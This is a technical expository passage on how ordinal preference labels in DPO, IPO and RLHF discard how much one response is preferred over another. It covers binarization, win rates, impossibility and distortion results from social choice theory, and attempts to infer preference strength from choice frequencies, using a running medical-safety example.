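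Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, points out that IPO's uniform target strengthens the signal from pairs with a small true score difference and weakens it for pairs with a large one. Rho's method does this deliberately, using a trained reward model to estimate each pair's score difference, then giving more weight to pairs with small differences and less to pairs with large ones. Rho treats a large difference as a sign that the pair is easy and the model might overfit to it. If a large difference instead meant that the improvement was important, the method would shift weight away from the important pairs. The ordinal data used to train the reward model do not establish which interpretation is right.

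### Steps that discard magnitude

Many datasets initially include some information about how strongly annotators preferred a response, but processing removes it. Lambert reports that annotators for early versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, marked their preference on an 8-point scale, with each end meaning that one of the two responses was far better. Anthropic's published Helpful and Harmless dataset records only which response the annotator preferred.

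This step is usually called binarization. A developer takes two scores for the same prompt, labels the higher-scoring response "chosen" and the other "rejected", and trains on those labels. A pair scored 90 and 20 becomes one win, and so does a pair scored 61 and 60. UltraFeedback pairs a high-rated response with a low-rated one in this way. Viano and colleagues note that the ratings in its binarized version come from a strong evaluator such as GPT-4, and their methods use the gap between the two ratings. Standard DPO on the same file uses only the chosen and rejected texts.

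In PRISM, participants rated each response from 1 to 100, and Chen and colleagues found that the median range among responses to the same prompt was 52 points. The usual method would convert these ratings into wins and losses, losing the size of the differences. Outsiders can seldom check what a developer did with such ratings, because few open models come with their human preference data and an account of how it was collected. Lambert names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best exceptions.

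A majority vote discards both the margin of the vote and the strength of each annotator's preference. Votes of 5 to 0 and 3 to 2 both become one win. The winner can even be the response that would lose if the strengths were added up. Suppose three annotators prefer the smoothly written reassurance about ibuprofen by 1 point each, and two pharmacists prefer the warning by 3 points each. The reassurance wins the vote 3 to 2, but the warning leads 6 points to 3 if the annotators' points are comparable.

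A tie indicates that little is at stake between two responses. Interfaces such as an early version of Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models' answers, let people choose a tie. The 8-point scale had no neutral middle, so people had to record a near coin-flip as a win. If the developer then drops the strengths, that win counts as much as any other. A developer could enter a tie as half a win for each response, which would give the pair a gradient proportional to $\sigma(z) - \tfrac12$. This is zero at the start of training, but once the model begins to favour either response, it moves the model back towards favouring neither. If the developer drops tied pairs instead, no term in the loss penalizes the model for using its limited movement on differences that people don't care about.

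Filtering by score gap is a cruder form of weighting that gives discarded pairs a weight of zero. Developers commonly filter with an external reward model. Others use the model being trained, as in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025), which measures difficulty by the score gap that DPO implies. Rho describes a filter in an earlier method, $\beta$-DPO, that samples pairs using a bell curve centred on a typical gap. Under such a curve, a pair three standard deviations from the centre is about 1% as likely to be selected as a pair at the centre. The filter would rarely select a pair with an unusually large gap, whether the gap came from a labelling error or from a vital correction that the model had just learned.

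### Win rates and leaderboards

Evaluation often also counts one win per prompt. A win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's response to another's. In the running example, Model B has a win rate of 67% against Model A, which corrects the medical error. If each model is instead compared with the original, and a tie counts as half a win, B's win rate is 83% and A's is 67%.

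Leaderboards that use Bradley–Terry scores for whole models also count every comparison equally. For two models, the fitted score difference is the logarithm of the ratio of wins to losses. Two wins and one loss put Model B ahead by $\log 2$, or about 120 points on the scale used for chess ratings. The lead would be the same if the medical prompt had been a third request for a birthday message. Visitors to a public leaderboard therefore set the weights by choosing what to ask, just as the mix of prompts sets them in a training set. Accuracy tests for reward models also weigh every pair equally when they report the share of pairs that a reward model orders correctly.

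IPO includes this count directly in its training objective. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the objective as a win rate minus the KL penalty, where the win rate is the average chance that people prefer the model's response to one from the model that produced the data.

A method with poor weights can therefore look good on a test that uses the same weights. Rho reports that his method led its closest competitor by about 5% in net win rate on a summarization task. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs using two scores computed from the model. Training on the chosen pairs, which made up 50% to 64% of the data, raised the average win rate by 13.58% over training on all of it. Such results are evidence that people or automatic judges prefer the new model's responses more often, but they can't show whether the prompts with worse responses were the ones that mattered most.

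### Wrong order and missing weight

All of this assumes that annotators ranked each pair correctly. But they can prefer the worse response, for instance because it is longer or sounds more confident. This is a separate problem, and the evidence for it comes from comparing responses to the same prompt.

Chen and colleagues examined 29,347 PRISM responses rated by 1,396 people. They estimated how each of twelve text features was associated with the rating, comparing only responses to the same prompt and adjusting for which model wrote the response and where it appeared on the screen. Length had the largest association, with an increase of one standard deviation corresponding to 5.56 more rating points. Relevance to the prompt was associated with 3.69 more points, and lists and headings with 1.93. Phrases expressing caution, which the ibuprofen warning depends on, were associated with only 0.05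 more points, too little to distinguish from zero. Yet before the conversations, participants had rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 88.7 out of 100 on average.

This may be partly because people take length as a sign of accuracy. Participants judged longer responses to be more factual and informative, but their judgments had almost no relation to the count of numbers and names, a crude measure of information. Chen and colleagues also cite Hosking and colleagues (2024), who found that people judge assertive responses to be more factual than they are. Other studies they cite found that reward models and automatic judges favour longer answers too, so replacing the annotators with a model doesn't remove the problem.

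The PRISM result does not establish that people chose long false answers over short true ones. The analysis is observational and didn't check whether each response was correct. Some of the preference for length may also be justified. The median response had only 57 words, and an automatic search of the written feedback found that 24% of participants asked for more detail, while 7% asked for brevity. When participants later compared two responses from the same model, the association with length persisted but fell to 1.84 points.

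The ibuprofen pair shows why the two faults need different remedies. If an annotator prefers the reassuring answer, training on that label makes the dangerous response more likely, and a pharmacist reviewing the label would reverse it. If the annotator picks the warning, the pharmacist would confirm the label, but the pair would still count no more than a spelling fix. In the case with ten style pairs and one adjustable weight, every label was correct and the probability of the warning still fell to 9%. With the medical label reversed, no pair would have opposed the change, and continued training would have driven that probability towards zero.

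Correcting for length can fix the order of some pairs, but each corrected pair still counts as one win, however large the improvement. Collecting preference strengths does not fix the order. The PRISM ratings used a scale from 1 to 100 and were still associated with length, so a developer who treated the differences between them as the sizes of improvements would give some pairs extra weight simply because one answer was longer.

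## Why ordinal labels leave the relative weights undetermined

Even with unlimited labels that all rank the responses correctly, a developer could not work out how much one improvement should count against another. Whitfill and Slocum prove this with two imaginary developers who would label every pair of responses the same way but want different models.

### Two developers with the same labels

The theorem concerns algorithms that take a set of ordinal labels and a feasible set (the models that training can reach) and return one model from the feasible set. No such algorithm returns the most preferred model for every feasible set and every possible preference. The proof is by contradiction.

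1. Take a feasible set with only two models, $\pi^{(1)}$ and $\pi^{(2)}$. They respond identically except on two prompts. $\pi^{(1)}$ gives the better response to $x_1$, and $\pi^{(2)}$ gives the better response to $x_2$.
2. Take two developers who agree, for every prompt, on which responses are better. The first cares more about $x_1$ and so prefers $\pi^{(1)}$. The second cares more about $x_2$ and prefers $\pi^{(2)}$.
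3. Because the developers agree on the order of any two responses, they produce identical ordinal datasets, whichever pairs they label and however many.
4. Given identical datasets and the same feasible set, the algorithm returns the same model to both. If it returns $\pi^{(1)}$, the second developer gets the wrong model. If it returns $\pi^{(2)}$, the first does. Either way it fails for one of them.

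In the running example, suppose the first developer is a health service, with the values used so far, and the second is a greeting-card company whose users rarely ask about medicines. Model A corrects the medical error, and Model B makes the other two improvements.

| | Label both record | Worth to health service | Worth to card company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | Warning wins | 100 | 0.1 |
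| Birthday message | Correct spelling wins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Email | Smoother version wins | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total for Model A | | 100 | 0.1 |
| Total for Model B | | 0.4 | 0.4 |

An algorithm that counts wins returns Model B, which suits the card company but leaves the health service 99.6 worse off than Model A would. An algorithm that returned Model A from the same three labels would be worse for the card company. A model that answered like A half the time and like B the other half would be worth 50.2 to the health service and 0.25 to the card company, less than each would get from the model that suits it better.

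Whitfill and Slocum point out that the theorem also covers methods that adjust for preference strength but estimate it with a reward model trained on ordinal labels. These methods still start from the same three wins. The theorem assumes that each label records the order without error, so it doesn't address whether the errors and disagreements in real labels carry extra information.

### What would settle the weights

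The two developers differ in their model-level preferences, meaning their preferences between whole models. Whitfill and Slocum assume that these preferences meet four conditions. Below, a mixture of two models is a model that responds to each prompt like one of them with a fixed probability and like the other the rest of the time.

- Completeness: given any two models, the developer prefers one or finds them equally good.
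- Transitivity: a developer who finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, finds P at least as good as R.
- Continuity: if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
- Independence: if P is better than Q, then mixing each of them with the same third model, in the same proportion, leaves the order unchanged.

These conditions hold exactly when there are scores $r(x,y)$ such that the developer ranks models by

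$$V(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y\mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

So a model's value is a sum over prompts, and each prompt contributes the average score of the model's responses to it.

The proof borrows a result from decision theory about choice under uncertainty. In that setting, a person chooses an act without knowing the state of the world, and the act yields some outcome in each state. Whitfill and Slocum replace states with prompts, outcomes with responses, and the act with the model. The value of a response depends on the prompt, since "Happy birthday" is a good response to one prompt and a useless one to another. The proof therefore uses the version of the result without the common assumption that an outcome is worth the same in every state, and this version gives the sum above.

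The formula has no separate term for how often users send a prompt, so the scores, and therefore the relative weights, have to reflect both frequency and importance. The card company may agree that a wrong answer about ibuprofen is dangerous and still give the prompt little weight because the question almost never comes up.

The scores are nearly unique. Recall that two sets of scores, $r$ and $r'$, rank all models the same way exactly when

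$$r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x), \qquad a > 0.$$

If $r'(x,y) = a\,r(x,y) + b(x)$ with $a$ positive, the two sets of scores rank all models alike, because $a$ scales every model's total by the same factor and $b(x)$ raises every total by the same amount. Conversely, suppose the totals $V$ and $V'$ rank all models alike. Then $V' = f(V)$ for some increasing function $f$. Under either set of scores, a mixture of two models has a total equal to the average of their totals, weighted by the mixing proportions. The function $f$ must therefore preserve weighted averages, which makes it a straight line, so $V' = aV + c$ with $a$ positive. The sum of $\pi(y\mid x)\,[r'(x,y) - a\,r(x,y)]$ is then the constant $c$ for every model. Changing a model's response to only one prompt must leave this sum the same, so the bracket must have the same value, $b(x)$, for every response to that prompt.

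The relative weights are fixed because the factor $a$ is the same for all prompts. The health service values the correction of the ibuprofen answer 500 times as much as the spelling fix, and no choice of $a$ and $b(x)$ changes that ratio.

Ordinal labels leave much more freedom because they require only that the preferred response to each prompt have the higher score. Each prompt's scores can therefore be multiplied by a different positive factor $a(x)$ without contradicting any label. For example, multiplying the health service's scores on the ibuprofen prompt by 0.001 reduces a gap of 100 to 0.1, which gives the card company's scores.

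### Why gaps within each prompt are not enough

Recording the relative sizes of the gaps between responses to each prompt would not fix this. Suppose the ibuprofen prompt has a third response, which tells the user to ask a pharmacist but gives no reason, and both developers think it gets 60% of the way from the reassurance to the full warning. The three responses then score 0, 60 and 100 for the health service, and 0, 0.06 and 0.1 for the card company. Both developers would find the referral exactly as good as a 60% chance of the warning and a 40% chance of the reassurance. They agree about the relative sizes of all the gaps on this prompt, but they still want different models.

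Whitfill and Slocum's proof shows that even an algorithm with complete information about relative gaps within each prompt would fail in the same way. They define a prompt-level preference as a preference between probability distributions over the responses to a prompt, and the two developers in the proof agree on all such preferences. A labelling scheme that gives 1 to the worst response to a prompt and 10 to the best has this weakness, because it records a gap of 9 for both the medical correction and the spelling fix.

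The missing information resembles an exchange rate. Someone who knows all the prices in Japan in yen and all the prices in Mexico in pesos still can't tell whether a Tokyo lunch costs more than one in Mexico City. One comparison across prompts can supply the rate. The developer could say what chance of correcting the ibuprofen answer is worth as much as a certain fix to the spelling in the birthday message. For the health service, that chance is 0.2%, because it values the correction at 100 and the spelling fix at 0.2. The card company would not trade the spelling fix even for a certain correction, which it values half as much. If the gaps within each prompt are known, $k-1$ such comparisons are enough to connect $k$ prompts.

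A comparison across prompts can also be ordinal. A developer's choice of Model A over Model B gives some information about the weights because the models do well on different prompts. The impossibility therefore applies to ordinal labels on responses to the same prompt, the kind found in preference datasets. Replacing these labels with choices between whole models would be slow. Whitfill and Slocum say a labeler might need weeks to decide between GPT-4o and Grok 3.

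### How far the result depends on its assumptions

Some developers would rather judge a model by its worst failure than by a total. Suppose one of them measures the share of safe answers to each of two questions about medicines and judges the model by the lower share.

| Model | Safe answers, ibuprofen | Safe answers, paracetamol | Lower share |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| Q | 0% | 100% | 0% |
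| R | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Half P, half R | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Half Q, half R | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The developer prefers P to Q, but this preference reverses when each is mixed with R in the same proportion. This violates independence, so no sum of scores represents the developer's preference.

The impossibility still holds, because an algorithm that succeeded for a wider range of preferences would also have to succeed for the two additive developers in the proof, and none can. The same problem arises among developers who judge a model by its worst failure. Model A still misspells a birthday message, and Model B still gives a dangerous answer. The health service considers the dangerous answer worse and a card company might consider the misspelling worse, but their labels would be the same.

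The remedy is different for a developer concerned with the worst failure, who needs to know how bad each response is on a scale common to all prompts. Knowing the gap between two responses isn't enough, since the same gap could separate a harmful answer from a safe one or a good answer from an excellent one. Adding a constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change a ranking by totals, but it can change which prompt has the lowest score.

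Someone who holds that no number of spelling fixes can make up for a medical danger violates continuity instead. Suppose one model is safe and spells well, a second is safe but makes a spelling mistake, and a third is dangerous but spells well. For this person, a mixture of the first and third models is worse than the second if it contains even a tiny share of the third, so no mixture is exactly as good as the second. A ranking of prompts by priority would serve this person better than numerical weights, but ordinal labels within each prompt don't contain that ranking either.

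Additivity also assumes that a good response to one prompt is worth the same however the model responds to other prompts. This assumption fails for a developer who wants the same answer to two phrasings of one question, or who expects the press to report the first dangerous error but not the tenth. In these cases, adding up values across prompts gives only an approximation, though it may still be much better than counting wins.

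The theorem concerns the preference of a single developer, but a company contains many people, and its choices may not form a consistent preference. If three teams of equal size rank three models in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, a majority prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, so there is no best model for more data to identify. The labels may also come from annotators whose priorities differ from the developer's. Labels with magnitudes would then give the annotators' weights, and the developer would still have to decide whether to adopt them.

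The assumption easiest to dispute is that an algorithm must succeed for every possible preference, because real developers don't hold all of them. If no improvement in a dataset is worth more than $R$ times any other, a model that wins on more than $R$ times as many prompts as its rival must have the larger total improvement. Model B wins two prompts to one, so it would be the right choice if $R$ were below 2. In practice $R$ can be large. It is already about 50 for Whitfill and Slocum's pairs on data structures and the nuclear family.

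Counting wins can also be a reasonable guess if a developer knows nothing that sets one prompt apart from another, because each win then has the same expected worth. But a developer can read the prompts and see that a question about blood thinners probably matters more than a request for a birthday message. The developer could write down such judgments, or have a language model estimate them, and choose Model A on that basis. The theorem still holds, because the weights then come from knowledge about the prompts and the labels supply only the order.

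### Prompts as voters

The theorem shows that some developer gets the wrong model, but not how much that developer loses. Distortion measures the loss as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total benefit to the benefit of the option chosen from ordinal data. If an algorithm returns Model B, the health service gets 0.4 where it could have had 100, a ratio of 250. Had the medical correction been worth 1,000, the ratio would have been 2,500, so there is no limit on how much an algorithm can lose if it must choose between the two models on labels alone. Mixing limits the loss as long as no option has negative value. The half-and-half mixture then keeps at least half of the best total, and a random choice among $m$ options keeps at least $1/m$ of it.

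Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask how much an algorithm can improve on this. As a simplification, they assume that a pretrained model has a fixed set of strategies for producing responses, and that further training changes only which strategy it uses for which prompt. They support this with findings that such training mostly reinforces existing abilities, for instance that base models already show the reasoning habits it brings out. The model maps prompts to a limited number of internal representations, and prompts with the same representation get the same strategy or the same random mix of strategies.

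This makes training resemble an election. Each prompt is a voter, each strategy is a candidate, and each ballot ranks the strategies by how good a response they give to that prompt. A group of prompts that the model treats alike is an electoral district with one winner. The algorithm chooses the winners and, within the limits of what the model can learn to distinguish, the district boundaries. The ballots record only the order of the strategies, not how much better one response is than another.

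Zhao and colleagues begin with an example that has one district, three prompts and three strategies. They use the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it on a ballot, so with three candidates first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. The table applies their example to three questions about medicines. The questions and individual values are illustrative, but the Borda scores and totals match the original.

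| Strategy | Harmless question 1 | Harmless question 2 | Ibuprofen with blood thinner | Total value | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: short answer, no warnings | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B: always refers to a doctor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C: answers with a warning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 3 |

Strategy A wins the Borda count although C has the higher total. C falls short of A by $\alpha$ on each of the first two prompts and beats it by $\beta$ on the third (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). C's total is therefore $2 - 2\alpha + \beta$, which exceeds A's total of 2 whenever $\beta$ is larger than $2\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.5. C is not the best strategy for any prompt, but it is nearly the best on two and tolerable on the third. Its Borda score would be the same if it were nearly useless on all three, as long as the order stayed the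 same.

The Borda count matters here because training a reward model leads to the same ranking. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the proof for one prompt whose annotators disagree. The proof assumes that the share of annotators who prefer one response to another is known exactly for every pair, and that the reward model can give every response any score. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, the average win rate that the scores imply for each response equals its actual average win rate, because otherwise changing its score would lower the loss. A higher score implies a higher average win rate, so the scores rank the responses by how often they beat a randomly drawn alternative, which is the Borda ranking.

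If each strategy in the three-prompt example gets one score across all prompts, the prompts take the place of the annotators. Each strategy wins two thirds of its comparisons with any strategy below it in the Borda ranking. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss then gives A the highest score, with 0.47 for A, 0 for C and −0.47 for B, up to an added constant.

A reward model can usually distinguish the three questions, even where the language model cannot, but Strategy C still doesn't get the highest total. The labels give one complete ranking per question, all of the same form, so they give no reason to spread the scores more widely on one question than on another. With a mild penalty on large scores, first, second and third place receive $g$, 0 and $-g$ on every question. The totals are then $g$ for A, 0 for C and $-g$ for B.

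Under the Borda count, C's second places put it ahead of B, which fits Halpern and colleagues' description of the rule as favouring widely acceptable compromises. C still loses because the rule treats every step in rank as equally large, and C's advantage lies in the size of the steps.

### How the possible loss grows

With three strategies, the loss in this example is modest. C's total can approach 3 but not reach it, so A always keeps at least two thirds of the best total. Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst case gets worse as the number of strategies $m$ grows. For any pretrained model and any training algorithm that uses only ordinal labels, there are values for the responses such that

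$$\frac{\text{average value of the best reachable model}}{\text{average value of the model the algorithm returns}} \;\ge\; c\,\sqrt{m},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on $m$. The result requires the prompts to far outnumber the strategies and the internal representations. It holds even if the labels are free of error, unlimited in number and collected during training.

For example, suppose there are 100 strategies and 1,000 prompts that share one representation. The prompts fall into ten groups of 100, and each group has a different top-ranked strategy. The algorithm has these rankings but must choose one mix of strategies for all the prompts. The shares in that mix add up to 100%, so at least one group's favourite gets 10% or less.

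Suppose the neglected group has the most at stake. Each of its prompts gets a value of 1 from the group's favourite strategy and almost nothing from the rest, while each of the other 900 prompts gets about 0.01 from every strategy. The algorithm's mix is worth at most 10 on the neglected group and about 9 on the others, or 19 in total. Always using the neglected group's favourite would have been worth about 109, almost six times as much. As in the argument about two developers, here extended to ten, the labels would have been the same whichever group had the most at stake, so the algorithm had no way to avoid the loss.

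The full proof must cover a model that can learn to tell some prompts apart. Zhao and colleagues consider random assignments of prompts to groups and show that some assignment spreads every group fairly evenly across the model's representations, however the model learns to sort the prompts. The algorithm then faces much the same problem within each set of prompts that the model represents alike.

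In this construction the values for each prompt add up to 1. That is a generous assumption, because it gives every prompt the same total stake and so partly supplies the missing link between prompts. A birthday message and a question about blood thinners would not satisfy it. The loss can grow with the square root of $m$ even so. (A companion theorem drops this assumption and allows a certain kind of noise in the labels.)

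A bound of this kind describes the least favourable values, chosen after the algorithm's choice is fixed. In the case above, the group with the most at stake happened to be the one the algorithm had neglected. The theorem gives no reason to think that real prompts follow this pattern, and no estimate of the average loss. Developers also cannot calculate the bound for a particular model, because nobody knows how to count a language model's strategies and the theorem leaves the constant $c$ unspecified. The bound does show that no algorithm using only ordinal labels, however many, can guarantee a fixed share of the achievable benefit for models of every size.

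A small amount of cardinal data can keep the distortion below a constant. Zhao and colleagues cite a result by Amanatidis and colleagues (2021) that a voting rule called Acceptable Range Voting does this with a number of cardinal queries proportional to $\log^2 m$, where $m$ is the number of candidates, here strategies. Each query obtains a voter's actual value for one candidate. The number must be per voter, here per prompt, because a handful of values for a whole dataset would leave almost every prompt without any. For 100 strategies, $\log^2 m$ is about 21, while there are 4,950 pairs of strategies to compare. This reduces the amount of data needed, but the number of queries also depends on the constant of proportionality, and every prompt still needs some values on a common scale. The guarantee is also for an ordinary election, and Zhao and colleagues know of no earlier work on distortion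 that lets the algorithm draw districts as well.

For some tasks, Zhao and colleagues suggest a cheaper workaround: annotators record a tie unless one response is significantly better. In the running example, the birthday message and the email would become ties, and the only remaining win would favour Model A. This works because "significantly better" sets one threshold for all prompts, which makes their labels roughly comparable. It can't distinguish a large improvement from a vast one, and they recommend it only where a simple division into success and failure is enough.

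### A test with backtracking

Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model stops to recheck or revise its reasoning, is a real example of Strategy C. It makes most answers a little longer than necessary and occasionally prevents a wrong one. Models seem unable to backtrack only when they need to. On ten reasoning problems, most of the backtracking by DeepSeek R1, a model trained to reason at length, didn't correct an error.

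The researchers wanted to know whether annotators would mark answers down for backtracking. They had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answer questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, and LiveBench, a broader benchmark. The main text gives a count of 50 questions, while the appendix describes 50 from each source. The model answered each question ten times. The researchers discarded the wrong answers, then paired the shortest correct answer without backtracking with the longest correct one that had it. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the annotator. It received either detailed instructions modelled on those from an early RLHF project or a brief request to pick the better response.

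| Questions and instructions | Prefers answer without backtracking | Prefers answer with backtracking |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, detailed | 78% | 22% |
| MATH, brief | 94% | 6% |
| LiveBench, detailed | 52% | 41% |
| LiveBench, brief | 70% | 30% |

Part of this could be a preference for short answers, but when the researchers used the shortest correct answer of each kind, the simulated annotator still chose the one without backtracking in 56% to 78% of cases. The evidence is weaker for LiveBench. The percentages there are consistent with there being only 27 usable pairs. If so, the result under detailed instructions was 14 pairs to 11, which could easily be due to chance. The study also used a model from early 2025 in place of human annotators throughout.

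More importantly, both answers in every pair were correct. This isolates the annotator's taste, but it leaves out the questions where backtracking is valuable because it corrects an otherwise wrong answer. A real dataset would include some of them. Suppose that out of 100 questions, the direct style is better by 0.05 on 90 because it is more concise, and backtracking turns a wrong answer worth 0 into a right one worth 1 on the other 10. The direct style wins 90 comparisons to 10, but backtracking brings a total gain of 10 against a total loss of 4.5. The experiment supports the assumption that annotators tend to prefer the direct answer when both are right. It did not measure how often backtracking corrects an answer, or train a model on the resulting labels to see whether it stopped backtracking.

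### A different source of distortion

The loss described so far can arise from a single person's preferences. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies a loss that arises when users disagree about the responses to one prompt. Suppose 60% of users slightly prefer response $a$, valuing it at 0.1 and $b$ at 0, while the other 40% strongly prefer $b$, valuing it at 1 and $a$ at 0. The average value is 0.06 for $a$ and 0.4 for $b$, but $a$ wins a vote if everyone reliably picks their favourite.

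Gölz and colleagues assume that each user chooses somewhat randomly, following their own Bradley–Terry model. A user picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u(a)-u(b))\big)$, where $u$ is a response's value to that user, between 0 and 1, and $\kappa$ sets how reliably choices follow values. With $\kappa = 10$, the users who slightly prefer $a$ pick it only 73% of the time, while the others almost always pick $b$. Response $a$ then wins 44% of comparisons, so $b$, the better response, wins more often. With $\kappa = 50$, users nearly always pick their favourite, and $a$ wins 60%.

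When each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 1.08 for $\kappa = 1$, 2.5 for $\kappa = 5$ and 5 for $\kappa = 10$. Unlike the bound from Zhao and colleagues, this one doesn't grow with the number of options, because the randomness reveals something about how strongly people feel. A method called Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. That method looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats on average in pairwise comparisons. RLHF and DPO do worse. For large $\kappa$, their distortion is at least about $\kappa$ even without a limit on distance from the reference model. With such a limit it can grow exponentially in $\kappa$, or without any bound if the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently.

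Measured losses can be far smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one training comparison per person, then measured the results on held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28, meaning it received about 78% of the value that the best fixed mix of coffees would have given it. A method that could serve different mixes to different groups lowered the distortion to 1.08. Brodkey and colleagues also prove that the distortion within a group approaches 1, or no loss, when nearly all its members share a favourite response that the model is allowed to give every time.

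Knowing who the users are would not help the health service in the same way. Gölz and colleagues analyse one prompt at a time and assume that the model can adopt the best behaviour on each, so prompts do not compete. In their setting, the loss disappears if all users have the same values and supply enough comparisons of every pair. The health service could also remove disagreement among annotators by having one pharmacist label its entire dataset. But even if that pharmacist chose reliably, the labels would still record one win each for the warning, the correct spelling and the smoother email.

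## Whether magnitudes can be inferred from ordinal data

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem assumes that labels record the order of responses without error, and that a developer may weigh prompts against each other in any way. But annotators make errors, and if they make more on close pairs than on clear ones, the error rate shows how far apart two responses are. Developers may also have less freedom to weigh prompts than the theorem allows. If the value of accuracy and the value of style stay the same from prompt to prompt, a comparison between a more accurate response and one with better style shows how to trade them off on every prompt.

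### Reading strength from choice frequencies

Suppose 1,000 annotators compare the same two responses and 731 prefer the first. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between the scores is the logarithm of the odds:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the choice frequency. Here $p$ is 0.731 and the gap is 1. If 881 annotators had preferred the first response, the gap would be 2. The link, meaning the function that turns a gap into a choice probability, is the same for every prompt, so a gap of 2 on one prompt counts twice as much as a gap of 1 on another. Choice frequencies would therefore tell the two developers in the proof apart. The health service, with a gap of 100 on the ibuprofen prompt, would practically always choose the warning. The card company, with a gap of 0.1, would choose it 52% of the time.

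In *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) turn this idea into a method for training an agent that never receives a reward. They assume that the learner knows the link, that equal scores give each option a 50% chance of being chosen, and that the link's slope stays above some positive number $\alpha$ for all possible gaps. Their program keeps a set of reward functions that fit the human answers so far. The agent asks the program for the reward of a trajectory (one complete run of actions). If the functions roughly agree on it, the program returns their value without new human comparisons. Otherwise, people compare the trajectory many times with a fixed reference trajectory, and the program converts the choice frequency into a gap and drops the functions that no longer fit.

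Wang and colleagues prove that any standard algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards can then find a near-optimal policy with no more runs than it would need if it received the rewards directly. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of human comparisons grows at most in proportion to $d^2/(\alpha^2 g^2)$, where $d$ measures the complexity of the possible reward functions and $g$ is the error that the algorithm tolerates.

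This method needs repeated judgments of the same pair. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that one label per pair can be enough if the pairs have something in common. They assume that the score is $r(x,y) = \theta^* \cdot \phi(x,y)$. Here $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features of the prompt and response, and $\theta^*$ contains one weight per feature, the same for all prompts. For a language model, $\phi$ could be the output of the pretrained network without its last layer. If $n$ labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and the comparisons cover every direction in which features can vary, the fitted weights $\hat\theta$ satisfy

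$$\|\hat\theta - \theta^*\|_{\Sigma} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C$ is a constant, and $\gamma$, like $\alpha$ above, shrinks as the possible scores get larger. The norm on the left counts an error in a given direction only to the extent that the compared responses differ in that direction.

Good weights on the compared pairs don't guarantee a good model. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four responses in which always choosing the highest fitted score loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the developer collects. Choosing the response whose lowest plausible score is highest penalizes responses that the data rarely cover, and the loss then falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

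If the probability that an annotator chooses one response over another depends in a known way on the worth of each, the relative weights can be inferred from ordinal labels. Whether annotators choose this way has to be established separately.

### Certainty and worth

The table shows what the Bradley–Terry model implies for gaps of different sizes. A reversal is a label that favours the response with the lower score.

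| Score gap | Choice frequency | One reversal in about |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2 labels |
| 1 | 73% | 4 labels |
| 2 | 88% | 8 labels |
| 4.6 | 99% | 100 labels |
| 10 | 99.995% | 22,000 labels |
| 100 | almost exactly 100% | $3\times10^{43}$ labels |

Whitfill and Slocum object that people can be equally certain about improvements that differ greatly in value. Almost everyone would choose a correctly spelled response over the same response with an obvious spelling error, and accurate health information over dangerous advice. If annotators make each choice 99% of the time, both improvements get a gap of 4.6, regardless of how much each one matters.

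The values in the running example can't produce such choices. As Bradley–Terry scores, a gap of 100 for the ibuprofen correction implies about 4 reversals in $10^{44}$ labels, and no annotator is that reliable. A gap of 0.2 for the birthday message implies that annotators prefer the correct spelling only 55% of the time, but people notice "brithday" far more often than that rate implies. Rescaling the values doesn't help, because their ratio is still 500. If the spelling fix has a gap of 4.6, the medical correction needs one of about 2,300, and if the medical correction has a gap of 4.6, annotators would prefer the correct spelling just 50.2% of the time.

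Carelessness also limits how large a gap can be inferred from frequencies. If an annotator clicks the wrong button once in 1,000 labels, no gap will appear larger than 6.9. Christiano and colleagues allowed for a 10% chance of a random answer, which keeps the reversal rate at 5% or higher even on the clearest pair. A developer could subtract the careless answers, but only if the error in their estimated rate were smaller than the rate of genuine reversals.

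Measuring even moderate gaps takes many labels. If labelers choose one option in a pair 99% of the time, there is a 37% chance that 100 labels will include no reversals. If they choose it 99.9% of the time, the chance is 90%. Whitfill and Slocum note that preference datasets typically contain only one comparison of each pair. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers who collect several take a majority vote and treat the split as noise.

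A reward model can partly make up for having only one label per comparison by pooling similar prompts, as in the result by Zhu and colleagues, and learning how often one kind of response wins. But if corrected spelling and corrected medical advice both nearly always win, their estimated win rates will be accurate but nearly equal.

### The cost of estimating large gaps

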